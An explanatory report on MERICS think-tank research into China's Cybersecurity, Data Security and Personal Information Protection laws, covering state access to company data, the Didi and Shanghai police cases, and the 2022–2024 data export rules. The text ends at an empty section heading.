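# MERICS research on China's data laws: data security, personal information and the data economy

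## MERICS and China's data laws, 2017–2021

China regulates data mainly through three national laws. The Cybersecurity Law (CSL) of 2017 covers networks, the Data Security Law (DSL) of September 2021 covers data of every kind, and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of November 2021 covers information about people. They determine where a company may store its data, what it may send abroad and which data it must protect most strictly. They apply to foreign firms in China and, in some circumstances, to firms with no office there. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin was commenting on Chinese data policy before the DSL and PIPL existed.

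The private German foundation Stiftung Mercator set up MERICS in 2013 because Germany lacked research on contemporary China despite close ties with the country, according to the foundation's *Explaining China*. MERICS analysts study developments in China and their consequences for Europe. The foundation is still the sole shareholder and supplied 52.6 percent of the funding in 2024. German ministries, the European Commission and the British Foreign Office also paid for projects, according to MERICS's *Governance*, though the institute keeps sole editorial control. On 22 March 2021 China's Foreign Ministry sanctioned ten Europeans and four institutions, including MERICS, in retaliation for EU sanctions over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The Chinese sanctions barred those affected from entering the country, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. The main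 MERICS authors on data are Rebecca Arcesati, who covers digital and technology policy, Kai von Carnap, who has also written on blockchain, and Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau. They work from Chinese laws, plans and press reports. A known weakness of this method is that information has become hard to get out of China. Von Carnap later co-wrote a report on this problem, the subject of MERICS's *The challenge of obtaining information from China, with Vincent Brussee*.

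### The three laws

The CSL took effect on 1 June 2017. It covers the building, running, maintenance and use of networks in mainland China. It binds "network operators", defined in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) as network owners, managers and service providers. (DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy into English.) Almost any company with an office network counts as a network operator. Critical information infrastructure operators have heavier duties. These are organisations in fields such as power, finance and water whose breakdown or data leaks might seriously endanger national security or the public interest. Article 37 requires them to store personal information and important data inside the mainland. If business makes an export "truly necessary", they must first go through a security assessment.

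The 2017 text applied outside China only to foreigners who attacked or otherwise endangered critical infrastructure and caused serious consequences. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 widened this to any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendment also raised the maximum fine for infrastructure operators that neglect their security duties from 1 million to 10 million yuan.

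The DSL followed on 1 September 2021, with a much broader scope. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. Everyone who collects, stores, uses, transmits or publishes data in the mainland must have a security management system and report incidents. Those who handle important data must also name a responsible person and send the authorities regular risk assessments. The DSL also imposes liability for data handling abroad that harms China's national security, its public interest or the lawful rights of its citizens and organisations, even if the foreign party does no business in China.

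The PIPL, the last of these laws, took effect on 1 November 2021. It mainly regulates the "personal information handler", an organisation or individual that decides for itself why and how to process information about people. It also covers state bodies, with exceptions, but not private or family use. The law applies to handlers abroad if they offer products or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour, and these handlers must set up an office or appoint a representative in the country. It therefore applies to a Munich web shop that sells to customers in Shanghai, even if the shop has no Chinese subsidiary. Fines in grave cases can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue.

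All three laws make the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) the coordinating regulator. The CAC, which looks like a government agency, is a second name for the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body. The party office was one of the two principal drafters of the 2026 amendment, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 3 of the amended CSL, in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, now explicitly places cybersecurity work under party leadership. The 2017 version of the article had no such clause.

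### The grades of data

Chinese law classifies data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do to the state and society, and also by the harm it could do to a person. The second scale comes from the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). The Data Security Law (DSL) created the first but left "important data" undefined. A 2024 national standard, described in Linklaters' *China* (2024), sorts data into core, important and general data. A State Council regulation in force since January 2025 then defined important data, as Clyde & Co's *What You Need to Know about China's Regulations* (2024) explains.

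| Grade | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary ("general") data | Everything that is neither important nor core |
| Important data | Data on specific fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision or scale, whose leak, destruction or misuse may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety |
| National core data | Data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests |
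| Personal information | Information related to an identified or identifiable person, except anonymised information |
| Sensitive personal information | Personal information whose leak or illegal use may easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property, such as biometrics, religion, health, financial accounts and location tracking, plus all data on children under 14 |

A company that holds personal information on 10 million or more people takes on duties of a handler of important data, whatever the information is about.

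Authority over the state-harm scale runs from the top down. Under Article 21 of the DSL, a national coordination mechanism oversees the catalogues of important data, and each region and ministry draws up its own specific list. Companies then grade their files within their sector's framework, according to a lawyers' post on LexBlog. The 2025 regulation also requires companies to identify and report important data, according to Cooley's *China Issues Network Data Security Management Regulations* (2024), after which the authorities confirm the grade. Sectors can also refine the scale. Guidelines for financial data use four grades, with ordinary data split into sensitive and routine, according to Linklaters' *New guidance on classifying data and identifying important data*.

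### One factory, three kinds of file

Suppose a German pump maker runs a plant with 2,000 employees in eastern China, and its lawyers have to grade its staff records, machine data and site maps.

The staff records are personal information, and the bank details for payroll, medical certificates and fingerprints for the factory gate are sensitive. On the state-harm scale the records are probably ordinary, since the 2024 standard generally excludes data that affects only individual citizens or the organisation itself. Consent is the harder problem. Article 13 of the PIPL waives it when the processing is necessary to manage staff under lawful labour rules and collective contracts, but Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information and doesn't mention employees. The text can be read either way on whether the waiver covers the fingerprints. It is also unclear whether a firm with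 labour rules but no collective contract can use the waiver.

Machine data, such as vibration readings and fault logs, would normally be graded as ordinary. If a log shows which worker ran the machine, that part is also personal information. The grade could rise if the pumps go into power stations and the readings expose weak points in the energy supply, or if there is enough data to show a whole industry's output. The general definition refers to "a certain scale" but gives no figure, so the lawyers need the responsible ministry's catalogue.

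Site maps are the hardest to classify. An evacuation plan is harmless, but a precise survey showing the plant's power connections and the naval dock next door might count as important data because of its region or precision. Here too, the definition sets no threshold in metres. If the survey contains state secrets, the secrecy law also applies. A pump maker seems unlikely to hold national core data, although the wording is too loose to rule it out.

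A firm that skips the risk assessments for important data can be fined up to 2 million yuan if serious consequences follow. The maximum fine for an unauthorised export is 10 million yuan in serious cases, a tier that appears in the Chinese text of Article 46 but is missing from the English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). A cautious company will therefore tend to classify data at a higher level, which means more paperwork.

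### The PIPL beside the GDPR

Lawyers often call the PIPL China's equivalent of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Bird & Bird's *An In-depth Analysis of China's Network Data Security Regime* does. The two laws give individuals similar rights, though they differ in other ways. Under the PIPL, people can see, copy, correct and delete their information, and can sue a company that refuses.

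Consent carries more weight in China's PIPL than in the GDPR. Under the GDPR it is one of six legal grounds of equal rank, and companies often rely on another, their "legitimate interests", which they must balance against those of the person concerned. The PIPL has no such ground, and a handler without consent must fit one of the listed exceptions, such as a contract, a legal duty or an emergency. The law also requires "separate consent" for passing information to another handler, publishing it, processing sensitive information and sending it abroad (English version by Creemers and Webster, 2021, in *Translation*).

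Both systems offer standard contracts and certification for transfers abroad. The European Commission can also declare that a foreign country protects data adequately, after which data may flow there without further authorisation. The PIPL has no comparable list of approved countries, though it allows for transfers under treaties. Unlike the GDPR, it requires infrastructure operators, and companies that handle more personal information than a threshold set by the CAC, to keep that information in China and pass a government security assessment before exporting it.

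The GDPR and the PIPL differ most on supervision. The GDPR requires each member state to have a data protection authority that acts with complete independence, including from its own government. Article 60 of the PIPL assigns supervision to the CAC, other central departments and local governments, without guaranteeing the independence of any of them. Chinese citizens can take a complaint about a private app to a regulator with real powers, but they have to take a complaint about a ministry to another part of the same party-state.

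### What MERICS expected

MERICS's earliest comment on the subject came in September 2020, when the two data laws passed in 2021 were still drafts or plans. On 8 September Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a Global Initiative on Data Security, whose eight points included open supply chains and opposition to the theft of important data, as The Diplomat's *China's Bid to Write the Global Rules on Data Security* (2020) reported. In MERICS's *China's Global Initiative on Data Security has a message for Europe*, Arcesati called the initiative "not so much a concrete proposal as a rhetorical exercise". MERICS saw it as a response to the Clean Network programme, the American campaign to keep Chinese suppliers such as Huawei out of other countries' networks.

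Arcesati was more interested in the initiative's timing than its content. The first high-level digital dialogue between the EU and China was days away, and less than two months earlier the EU's top court had struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. MERICS expected Beijing to use the transatlantic dispute to present itself as a trusted partner, perhaps by pointing out that its planned privacy rules drew on the GDPR, but doubted this would win over Europeans worried about Chinese surveillance. The initiative may have been rhetoric, but Beijing put diplomatic work into promoting it to a wider audience than the MERICS comment had considered. China later sought support in Europe, Central Asia and Africa, according to DigiChina's *China's 'Global Data Security Initiative'* (2022).

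By June 2021, the text of China's Data Security Law (DSL) was available. In MERICS's *Germany's China policy + Data security law + Hong Kong*, Arcesati wrote that the party regards data as a factor of production, an economic input like land or labour, and as a strategic resource on which state security depends. Arcesati called the DSL "a tool for safeguarding and strengthening the party's power" and wrote that it could also force technology companies to hand over data. In this view, data is primarily a national asset, whereas a privacy law is concerned first with the person the data describes.

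The legal texts support this for the DSL. Data that could seriously harm only one citizen will generally not count as important data, because the grade is based on harm to the state and society. The name of the top grade also suggests this focus. DigiChina's editors noted that "core national data" could equally well be translated as "core State data". The contrast is less clear for the Chinese system as a whole, because the PIPL, which followed two months later, gave individuals enforceable claims against companies.

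Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University and co-translator of the PIPL, said in the China-Britain Business Council's 2022 podcast *Private Data, Public Rules* that the new regime was "smart regulation" and about far more than punishment. The grading system fits that description, since it puts the heaviest duties on the data that could do the most damage. His reading is partly compatible with that of MERICS, because a government can regulate skilfully and strengthen its own control at the same time. They differ over the vagueness of the rules, where MERICS warned that the loose definition of national core data left officials wide discretion and that geopolitical tension could influence how they used it against foreign firms. The example of the factory's site maps suggests that this warning was fair.

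A first test came on 2 July 2021, when the authorities opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi, which had just listed its shares in New York. In MERICS's *Crackdown on tech firms + CCP centenary + Hong Kong National Security Law*, the analyst John Lee concluded that national security and government oversight came first, but that regulators were also adjusting the rules to let a desirable level of data transfer abroad continue. State media said that companies like Didi must not build "super databases" of personal information larger than the state's own, which suggests that the concern was not only passengers' privacy.

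That summer, Arcesati and Lee discussed the broader changes in a MERICS podcast, *China's evolving data governance regime*, which presented China as moving from a largely unregulated data environment to a highly regulated one. The podcast was right about the direction but overstated how unregulated China had been. Since 2017 the CSL had required network operators to obtain consent for collecting personal information, and infrastructure operators to store their data in China. MERICS was more accurate about the pace. In June it had forecast a complex and probably lengthy process, with detailed rules arriving over months and years and considerable compliance costs for Chinese and foreign companies. The State Council's implementing regulation for the three laws did not take effect until forty months after the DSL did.

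## State access to company and personal data, 2021–2026

In June 2021 Arcesati warned that the Data Security Law (DSL) could force technology companies to hand over data. MERICS later described two ways company data reaches the Chinese state. Police or security officials demand it, or companies must send it, whether or not anyone is under investigation, through a "trusted actor", a body that the state controls or has links to.

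### Legal demand

Article 35 of the DSL applies when the police or state security agencies obtain data to safeguard national security or investigate crimes. As translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), it requires them to complete "strict approval procedures" first, and the organisations and people concerned must then cooperate. The article leaves the procedures to other state rules. It doesn't name the approving body, require a judge's warrant or give the company a way to appeal.

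A company that refuses to give data to the Chinese police faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and its responsible managers face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. The penalties are much harsher for giving a foreign court or police force data stored in China without Beijing's approval. A company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence if the consequences are serious. The fine for refusing the Chinese police is trivial for a company the size of Alibaba, so the pressure to comply must come mainly from elsewhere, such as the state's power over licences, share listings and executives.

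MERICS's *Fragmenting Cyberspace* (von Carnap, Hmaidi and colleagues, 2023) says that Chinese citizens and organisations "must share data with the authorities on request or face financial penalties". This is broader than the duty in the law, which requires an approval procedure and restricts requests to matters of security and crime. That restriction is less strict than it appears, because Article 4 ties the law to Xi Jinping's "overall national security concept", which extends security to the economy, culture and society.

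Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, under which all organisations and citizens must support intelligence work "in accordance with law", is similarly disputed. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the trade analyst Cory (2026) acknowledges that the translator Jeremy Daum doubts the article was meant to require active help in gathering information. But Cory argues that the exact limits of the duty matter less than the lack of any check on it. China has no independent court that could stop the state from taking a company's data, and no rule requiring disclosure when it does. This is the stronger argument for the MERICS position, because the legal duty is narrower than MERICS suggested but outsiders can't tell whether officials keep to its limits.

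The same duty covers foreign companies in China. Von Carnap and colleagues described a possible scenario in which police conducting political surveillance ask BMW to unlock conversations recorded in its cars. They cited no case in which this had happened.

In a 2023 interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, *TikTok's power to say no is shrinking by the day*, Arcesati said that Chinese companies including Alibaba and Didi had for years resisted the party's requests for data, and that getting the data was "not as straightforward" for the government as some people thought. Arcesati believed that the campaign against the big internet companies, which began in late 2020, was weakening this resistance.

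### Trusted actors

The second route is most developed in finance. Alipay and WeChat Pay, the two dominant payment apps, used to settle payments directly with banks, and the central bank saw little of the individual transactions. Since mid-2018 they have had to send payments that involve bank accounts through Wanglian, a clearinghouse set up under the central bank. Institutions tied to the central bank hold the largest combined stake, while Alipay and Tencent's payment company each own just under 10 percent.

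Two credit agencies were meant to do something similar for loans. Baihang, licensed in 2018, is 36 percent owned by an internet finance association that the central bank oversees. Eight private firms, including the credit arms of Tencent and of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, hold 8 percent each. Pudao, licensed in 2020, is 35 percent owned by its largest shareholder, a financial holding company of the Beijing city government. Its private shareholders include the phone maker Xiaomi.

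Private firms had a commercial reason not to share their data. Purchase and repayment records let a lender like Ant judge borrowers better than its rivals can. Sharing them with a common agency would give that advantage away, partly to competitors who own shares in the same agency. Wanglian didn't have this problem because payments had to pass through it, whereas a credit agency depends on what its members choose to submit. Arcesati said in the netzpolitik.org interview that by 2023, after the authorities had forced Ant to restructure, a state-affiliated company was managing access to consumer credit data.

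Official backing doesn't guarantee that people will use a new digital service. MERICS reported that 90 percent of China's 1,600 e-hospitals, which offer medical services online, stood unused. The figure measures demand for a service, not refusals to share data, so it is only indirect evidence about data sharing. Still, it suggests that the state can't yet see all the data its systems were built to collect.

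### Apple, Didi and the Shanghai police

Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to servers owned by a state company to comply with the Cybersecurity Law. According to von Carnap and colleagues, it then reportedly handed over the encryption keys, which gave the government access to photos, emails and locations. Their source, a New York Times investigation of May 2021, makes the narrower claim that Apple stored the keys in the Chinese data centre, where state employees ran the machines. Apple said it had never compromised its users' security. The arrangement made access much easier for the authorities, but it does not show that they used that access.

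On 21 July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about €1.2 billion, after an investigation that began in July 2021. It also fined Didi's chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The official statement, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022), lists 16 violations involving 64.7 billion pieces of personal information. Didi had collected nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and 107 million pieces of facial recognition data, and had stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text. The CAC also accused the company of data handling that seriously affected national security, but kept the details secret.

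The MERICS analyst Brussee argued in *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing's rectification of tech sector* (August 2022) that national security was probably the real motive behind the Didi case. The CAC had reportedly asked Didi not to list in New York, apparently because it feared that American law enforcement could force the company to hand over data on Chinese citizens. Didi listed anyway, and the review began two days later. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *The Didi Case and the Party's Influence over Data Enforcement* also described the investigation as apparent retaliation. Didi lost almost 80 percent of its value during the investigation.

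The timing supports this reading, but one of Brussee's legal arguments is weaker. Brussee wrote that the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) makes the CAC only a coordinator, so it had to turn privacy into a security matter before it could act alone. But Article 60 also gives the CAC supervisory duties and counts it among the departments that Article 66 allows to impose fines. The case is often cited as evidence of state access, but the published findings were that the company collected too much data, and they include no refused request for passenger data. The reported dispute was about keeping that data away from another government.

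Around the start of July 2022, someone offered nearly 24 terabytes of data from a Shanghai police database for sale at 10 bitcoin, then about $200,000. The seller claimed the data covered one billion people and included several billion case records, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shanghai data leak*. Nobody confirmed the full number, but journalists checked details in the published sample and found them correct.

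Hmaidi and Arcesati wrote in *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection* that the Shanghai police database had been open to anyone, without a password, for more than a year and ran on software from 2017. The data was also poor, with three different date formats and no ethnicity recorded for 76 percent of the people in the sample. MERICS took this as further evidence that predictive policing in China was still at an early stage and that the authorities were collecting far more data than they could use. This usefully corrects accounts that equate state access to data with state knowledge, although one city's database is limited evidence for the whole country.

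Censors quickly removed public reactions to the leak. Premier Li Keqiang told a cabinet meeting that the government must protect personal information better, but he did not mention the leak (Fortune 2022). The authorities also summoned executives of Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the database. However, Article 40 of the DSL requires state bodies to supervise how contractors protect the data they store for them, so the police shared the responsibility.

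### State bodies under the PIPL

In November 2023 von Carnap and colleagues wrote that the PIPL "only constrains mishandling of personal information by commercial actors". As a statement about the law, this is wrong. Article 33 applies the PIPL to state organs, and the four articles after it set special rules for them, in the English version in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021):

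- State organs must follow the powers and procedures laid down in law and may not go beyond what their legal duties require (Article 34).
- They must notify people that they are handling their information (Article 35).
- They must store the information in mainland China and carry out a security assessment before sending it abroad (Article 36).
- Other organisations that manage public affairs under a law or regulation must follow the same rules when they carry out those duties (Article 37).

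Hmaidi and Arcesati had got this right sixteen months earlier in a MERICS comment on the Shanghai leak. They wrote that the PIPL "also created new obligations for authorities", including the police ministry, with broad exemptions for law enforcement and state security. Arcesati also co-wrote the chapter that contains the later statement.

The exemptions for state bodies are broad. A state body doesn't need consent for anything necessary to its legal duties. It doesn't have to notify people if another law requires secrecy or if telling them would impede its work, and in those cases they also lose the right to see and copy their records. A police force building a file on a dissident could easily meet these conditions. Article 34 still bars state bodies from collecting more than necessary, but people can't invoke that rule if they don't know a file exists.

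Enforcement against state organs is weaker still. Companies that break the PIPL risk heavy fines, but Article 68 sets no fine for state organs that do. A higher authority or a data protection department orders the organ to correct the problem, and the officials responsible face unspecified sanctions.

Victims can't rely on collective lawsuits either. Article 70 gives the right to file them to prosecutors, consumer organisations designated by law and organisations chosen by the CAC, although Hmaidi and Arcesati wrote that it lets citizens file a class action. Individuals can sue when a handler rejects a request about their data, and on paper they can also claim damages. MERICS thought it unlikely that people affected by the Shanghai leak would obtain redress. The articles on state organs support that forecast, and they support the practical point of the November 2023 sentence more than its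 wording.

### Compulsory sharing for economic ends

Article 35 of the Data Security Law lets security agencies demand data, but it doesn't let an economic ministry demand a manufacturer's production data to help domestic industry. In December 2023 MERICS reported that it had found no policy or public debate in China pointing to compulsory data-sharing for economic purposes. This matters to European manufacturers because they worry at least as much about Chinese competitors getting their data as about the police getting it.

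MERICS still saw a risk, and its earlier work helps explain why. *China activates data in the national interest*, published in July 2022, described Beijing's habit of collecting data from companies "on vague public interest grounds". According to the paper, the new category of "public data", which covers information that public management and service bodies generate or process, would put businesses on alert. Brussee wrote that China's leaders wanted data to move freely within the country, including from companies to government, as far as national security allowed. Officials with that aim and wide discretion may be able to get data from companies that have no formal duty to share it.

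In a more recent example from robotics, the Chinese firms AgiBot and Fourier have released training datasets that they could have kept from competitors. Cory cites a study by the American research organisation RAND that attributes this to state pressure to build shared infrastructure for the industry. If RAND is right, informal pressure can produce economic data-sharing without a law that compels it. But this is a single example, and companies also publish datasets to attract developers and set standards, so the evidence on informal pressure is suggestive at best. The December 2023 finding still holds for formal rules.

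### European data in China

MERICS expected the same powers to cause problems for data entering China. Von Carnap and colleagues argued that a Chinese company that collects personal information in Europe can't guarantee that the authorities won't see it once it is in China. Their main example was BGI, China's leading genomics company. In 2020 or 2021 (MERICS gives both dates), the Polish Academy of Sciences cancelled a partnership with BGI to create a genomic map of Poland. American security officials had warned that such data might help the Chinese military to identify vulnerabilities in foreign populations, and BGI does genetic research with the People's Liberation Army. The academy cancelled because of this risk, and MERICS reported no evidence that Polish data had reached the military.

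China guards its own genetic data closely. In 2018 its science ministry fined BGI for illegally exporting human genome information.

In February 2023 Arcesati argued in *Fragmenting data governance* that Europe should take such risks more seriously without cutting off all data flows. A TikTok ban, then under discussion in Washington, would look like an overreaction in Brussels. Anyone could buy Americans' data from commercial brokers, and Beijing already used American social media for its influence campaigns. Arcesati wanted Europe to review the activities of Chinese firms, screen investments, strengthen its cyber defences and protect sensitive research. The proposal also covered research ethics, since European scientists had worked with Chinese police on studies that used DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans, probably taken without consent. The point about brokers applies less to Europe, where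 privacy law restricts that trade.

In April 2023, von Carnap and Hmaidi published *Europe should regulate TikTok, not ban it*, an outside article listed on MERICS's *Digital China* page. Arcesati made the argument more fully in the netzpolitik.org interview. She said that TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, could not refuse Beijing, and that the CAC controlled a board seat at one of its key subsidiaries. She therefore thought bans on official devices made sense, since civil servants handle sensitive information, but said a general ban would restrict free speech and copy China's own treatment of foreign platforms.

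Arcesati was more worried about manipulated content than stolen data, but conceded that there was little evidence so far of successful manipulation at scale. Arcesati hoped that the audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act would expose any manipulation. In the documented misuse of data, someone inside the company had used location data to check whether employees were meeting Forbes journalists.

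Europe's largest penalty over Chinese access to personal data came under its privacy law, not the Digital Services Act. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission, TikTok's lead privacy regulator in the EU, fined the company €530 million for letting staff in China access Europeans' personal data and failing to tell users where it went. The commission gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers, according to the think tank CEPA. TikTok said it would appeal. When CEPA described the case later in 2025, European courts had not yet ruled on whether companies can legally send personal data to China at all.

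The decision fits the MERICS preference for general rules over bans by nationality. Under the GDPR, a company that exports personal data must ensure protection essentially equivalent to Europe's, so the regulator didn't have to prove that Beijing had taken any data. The secrecy of Chinese state access makes the security debate hard to settle, but here it counts against the exporter. In practice, the remedy is weak because storing data in Europe doesn't prevent access from China. TikTok is spending €12 billion on a programme to store European data in Norway, Ireland and Finland, but CEPA notes that it still relies on engineers in China to moderate content and tune the algorithm.

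The Austrian privacy group noyb is testing the same principle more widely. In 2025 it filed complaints against TikTok, AliExpress, Shein, Temu, WeChat and Xiaomi.

By autumn 2025 MERICS had turned to vehicle data. Modern vehicles record their drivers and surroundings, and Chinese brands are selling more of them in Europe. In *Europe's vehicle-data gap*, the MERICS analyst Chang wrote that China keeps sensitive vehicle data in the country, while the EU has no comparable system for non-personal data. Chang called this concerning because the National Intelligence Law and other legislation require Chinese companies to provide data to their government. Daum's doubts about that law apply here too, and the comment cites no case of a carmaker passing European data to Beijing.

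A driver's location history is personal data, so a privacy regulator could treat its transfer to China much as the Irish Data Protection Commission treated TikTok's transfers of user data. But there is a regulatory gap, because aggregated data such as traffic flows and charging patterns can fall outside the GDPR even when it reveals how a country's power grid works.

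## Sending data out of China, 2022–2026

China restricts data exports far more than the EU does, and its restrictions cover industrial data as well as personal information. The three data laws required a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for some exports, but companies had no working procedure until the CAC issued one in July 2022. The procedure took effect on 1 September 2022, and companies already exporting data had six months to make their transfers comply.

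Von Carnap and colleagues explained that China's data export rules cover access from abroad as well as file transfers, so an engineer in Stuttgart who opens a record on a Shanghai server is exporting it.

### The 2022 rules

Article 4 of the measures, translated in DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), requires a company to apply for a security assessment in these cases:

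- It exports important data, in any quantity.
- It exports personal information and is a critical information infrastructure operator, or handles the personal information of more than 1 million people.
- It has exported the personal information of 100,000 people, or the sensitive personal information of 10,000, since 1 January of the previous year.
- The CAC requires an assessment for some other reason.

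The 1 million rule applied to large companies even if they exported very little data. A retailer with 2 million Chinese customers needed an assessment to send a single address to its head office abroad. Von Carnap and colleagues left this rule out of their flowchart of the export regime. They also applied the 100,000 figure to companies that process that many people's data, but under the measures it refers only to people whose data has been sent abroad.

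The company must first assess for itself whether the export is lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data is, what could go wrong during and after the transfer, and whether the foreign recipient can protect it. It also needs an agreement with the recipient that covers storage periods and onward transfers. The provincial office of the CAC then has five working days to check that the file is complete. The national office has seven more to accept the case and another 45 to decide it. An application should therefore take about eleven weeks, but the CAC can extend the last period, and the measures set no limit on the extension. Officials also consider the laws and cybersecurity of the recipient's country, which the exporter cannot change. Under the 2022 measures, an approval lasted two years.

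A company exporting smaller amounts of personal information could instead sign the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient or have an approved institution certify its data handling. The CAC published the contract only in February 2023, along with a form for assessing the transfer's impact, which Legal60's *China Releases New Regulation On Cross-Border Data Transfers* calls burdensome. Neither option was available for important data.

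In October 2023 MERICS's *Data export rules+ Beijing's silence on Hamas attacks* said that, judging by public information, the CAC had approved hardly any applications. The measures require the CAC to notify applicants of its decisions but don't require it to publish them, so outsiders couldn't easily tell refusals from pending applications.

A complete application filed by 1 March 2023, when the six-month period ended, should normally have received an answer by about the end of May. If approvals were still rare in October, the CAC was probably rejecting many applications, returning incomplete ones or taking much longer than the standard period.

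### Data ports

Chinese policymakers knew that the export rules could hurt the digital economy. One of their responses was the "data port", an area with its own legal status, network equipment and specialist staff for handling cross-border transfers. The Ministry of Commerce started the programme with a plan in August 2020. In *Beijing's watchful eye on all data flowing in and out of China* (July 2022), von Carnap counted five data ports under construction in existing free trade zones, most due to open by 2025.

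Shanghai wanted its Lingang zone to attract 100,000 firms and put a state-owned company in charge of legal oversight. Hainan hoped to host Chinese websites that people abroad couldn't reach. The Nansha zone in Guangzhou, connected to a submarine cable to Africa and Europe, aimed to complement or replace Hong Kong as a landing point. Von Carnap saw the ports as a way to make oversight easier by concentrating traffic, and doubted that Western democracies would recognise them.

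In November 2023 von Carnap and colleagues suggested that China might one day manage data transfers through these ports as harbours manage ships. They thought the policy was less about the type of data than about who exported it and from where. The rules have since developed differently. Since March 2024 each free trade zone has been able to draw up a "negative list" of data that still needs an export procedure, and companies in the zone can send everything else abroad without one. These lists mainly deal with the type and volume of data, and the national rules don't oblige companies elsewhere to use a port.

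The zones have been slow to issue negative lists. Only a few have done so, and some of those lists cover a single industry, according to *Economic Security and Digital Trade* (2026), a report by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium). In September 2024 the Ministry of Commerce, the CAC and other agencies called for work on a national list for all the zones.

### The "data island"

In the data flows chapter of the November 2023 MERICS report, von Carnap and Arcesati wrote that China was not yet a "data fortress" but increasingly resembled an island where the government controls which ships may come and, especially, go. In their account, China controlled data flows because its leaders feared that foreign governments would get hold of sensitive data, and because they wanted Chinese companies to be the ones that profited from it.

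MERICS qualified its image of China as an island, writing that getting data out was "difficult, but not impossible". Most categories could leave with approval, and the storage rules mainly affected larger companies. Beijing also had a strong reason to keep data flowing, because China and Hong Kong together accounted for 23 percent of the world's cross-border data traffic in 2019. In MERICS's view, whether China became more isolated depended on how officials enforced the laws and whether the CAC went through with a relaxation it had just proposed.

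Most of the research for the report ended in December 2022, according to its acknowledgements, when the export measures were four months old and companies still had until March 2023 to comply. The report also covers policy changes up to the autumn of 2023, but its account of companies' experience is probably based mostly on the first, most confused months of the regime.

### The relaxation

The CAC published the draft relaxation on 28 September 2023. It would remove the export procedures for several ordinary situations, including international trade, academic cooperation and cross-border manufacturing. Companies would have to treat data as important only if the authorities had notified them or publicly classified it that way. MERICS reported that Premier Li Qiang was said to support the change, which came as the leadership worried about the economy. Both Chinese and foreign firms had complained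 about the old rules.

MERICS called the draft an apparent setback for hardliners but cautioned that the concessions might be part of a truce with private companies while regulators worked out how to make party-state control effective. Arcesati said the tension between security and openness was "far from resolved".

The CAC approved the final rules on 28 November 2023 but did not publish them until 22 March 2024, when they took effect immediately. They came out three days after a State Council plan to attract foreign investment, and this timing supports MERICS's view that falling investment was a motive. WilmerHale's *China Finalizes Rules to Ease Data Export Compliance Burden* (2024) noted that the draft's title had put "regulating" data flows before "promoting" them and that the final title reversed the order.

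| Type of export | From September 2022 | From March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Important data | Security assessment | Security assessment, but only if the authorities have notified the company or published the classification |
| Non-sensitive personal information | Counted from 1 January of the previous year. 100,000 people or more: security assessment. Fewer: standard contract or certification | Counted from 1 January of the current year. 1 million people or more: security assessment. 100,000 to 1 million: standard contract or certification. Fewer: no procedure |
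| Sensitive personal information | Same counting period. 10,000 people or more: security assessment. Fewer: standard contract or certification | Same counting period. 10,000 people or more: security assessment. Fewer: standard contract or certification |
| Any personal information from a company handling data on more than 1 million people | Security assessment | The size of the company's holdings no longer matters |
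| Validity of an assessment | Two years | Three years |

Stricter rules still apply to critical infrastructure operators. Exemptions also cover personal information that a company needs to send abroad to fulfil a contract with the person, such as a hotel booking or an online order, and staff data needed for human resources management. Companies can leave exempt employee data out of the count, according to Inside Privacy's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows*.

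For example, a furniture company might send its foreign parent the names and purchase histories of 150,000 Chinese customers for market research. None of the data is sensitive or important, the company is not an infrastructure operator, and it holds data on fewer than 1 million people. Under the 2022 rules, it would have needed a security assessment because it exceeded the limit of 100,000 people. Article 8 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) allows it to use a standard contract or certification instead.

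The counting period can make an even bigger difference. Suppose the company exports 80,000 of the records in one year and the other 70,000 in the next. The old rules added the two years together, so the company still needed an assessment in the second year. The new rules count each year separately, and neither total reaches 100,000, so the company needs none of the three procedures. It must still meet the ordinary duties of the Personal Information Protection Law, such as telling customers about the transfer.

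In April 2024 MERICS's *Cross-border data flows + "Low altitude economy" + Foreign investment* called the changes a "significant relaxation". It described the exemption for exporting data on fewer than 100,000 people as an increase from 10,000, but the lower figure came from the 2023 draft. The 2022 rules had no exemption for small exports, so the change was larger than MERICS suggested. MERICS also wrote that handling important data turns a company into a critical infrastructure operator. The law treats these as separate categories, so a company can hold important data without becoming an operator.

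MERICS had better support for its view of who would still have trouble sending data abroad. It said the definition of important data remained vague, and that large companies in pharmaceuticals, finance and intelligent vehicles would still face security reviews.

### The costs to companies

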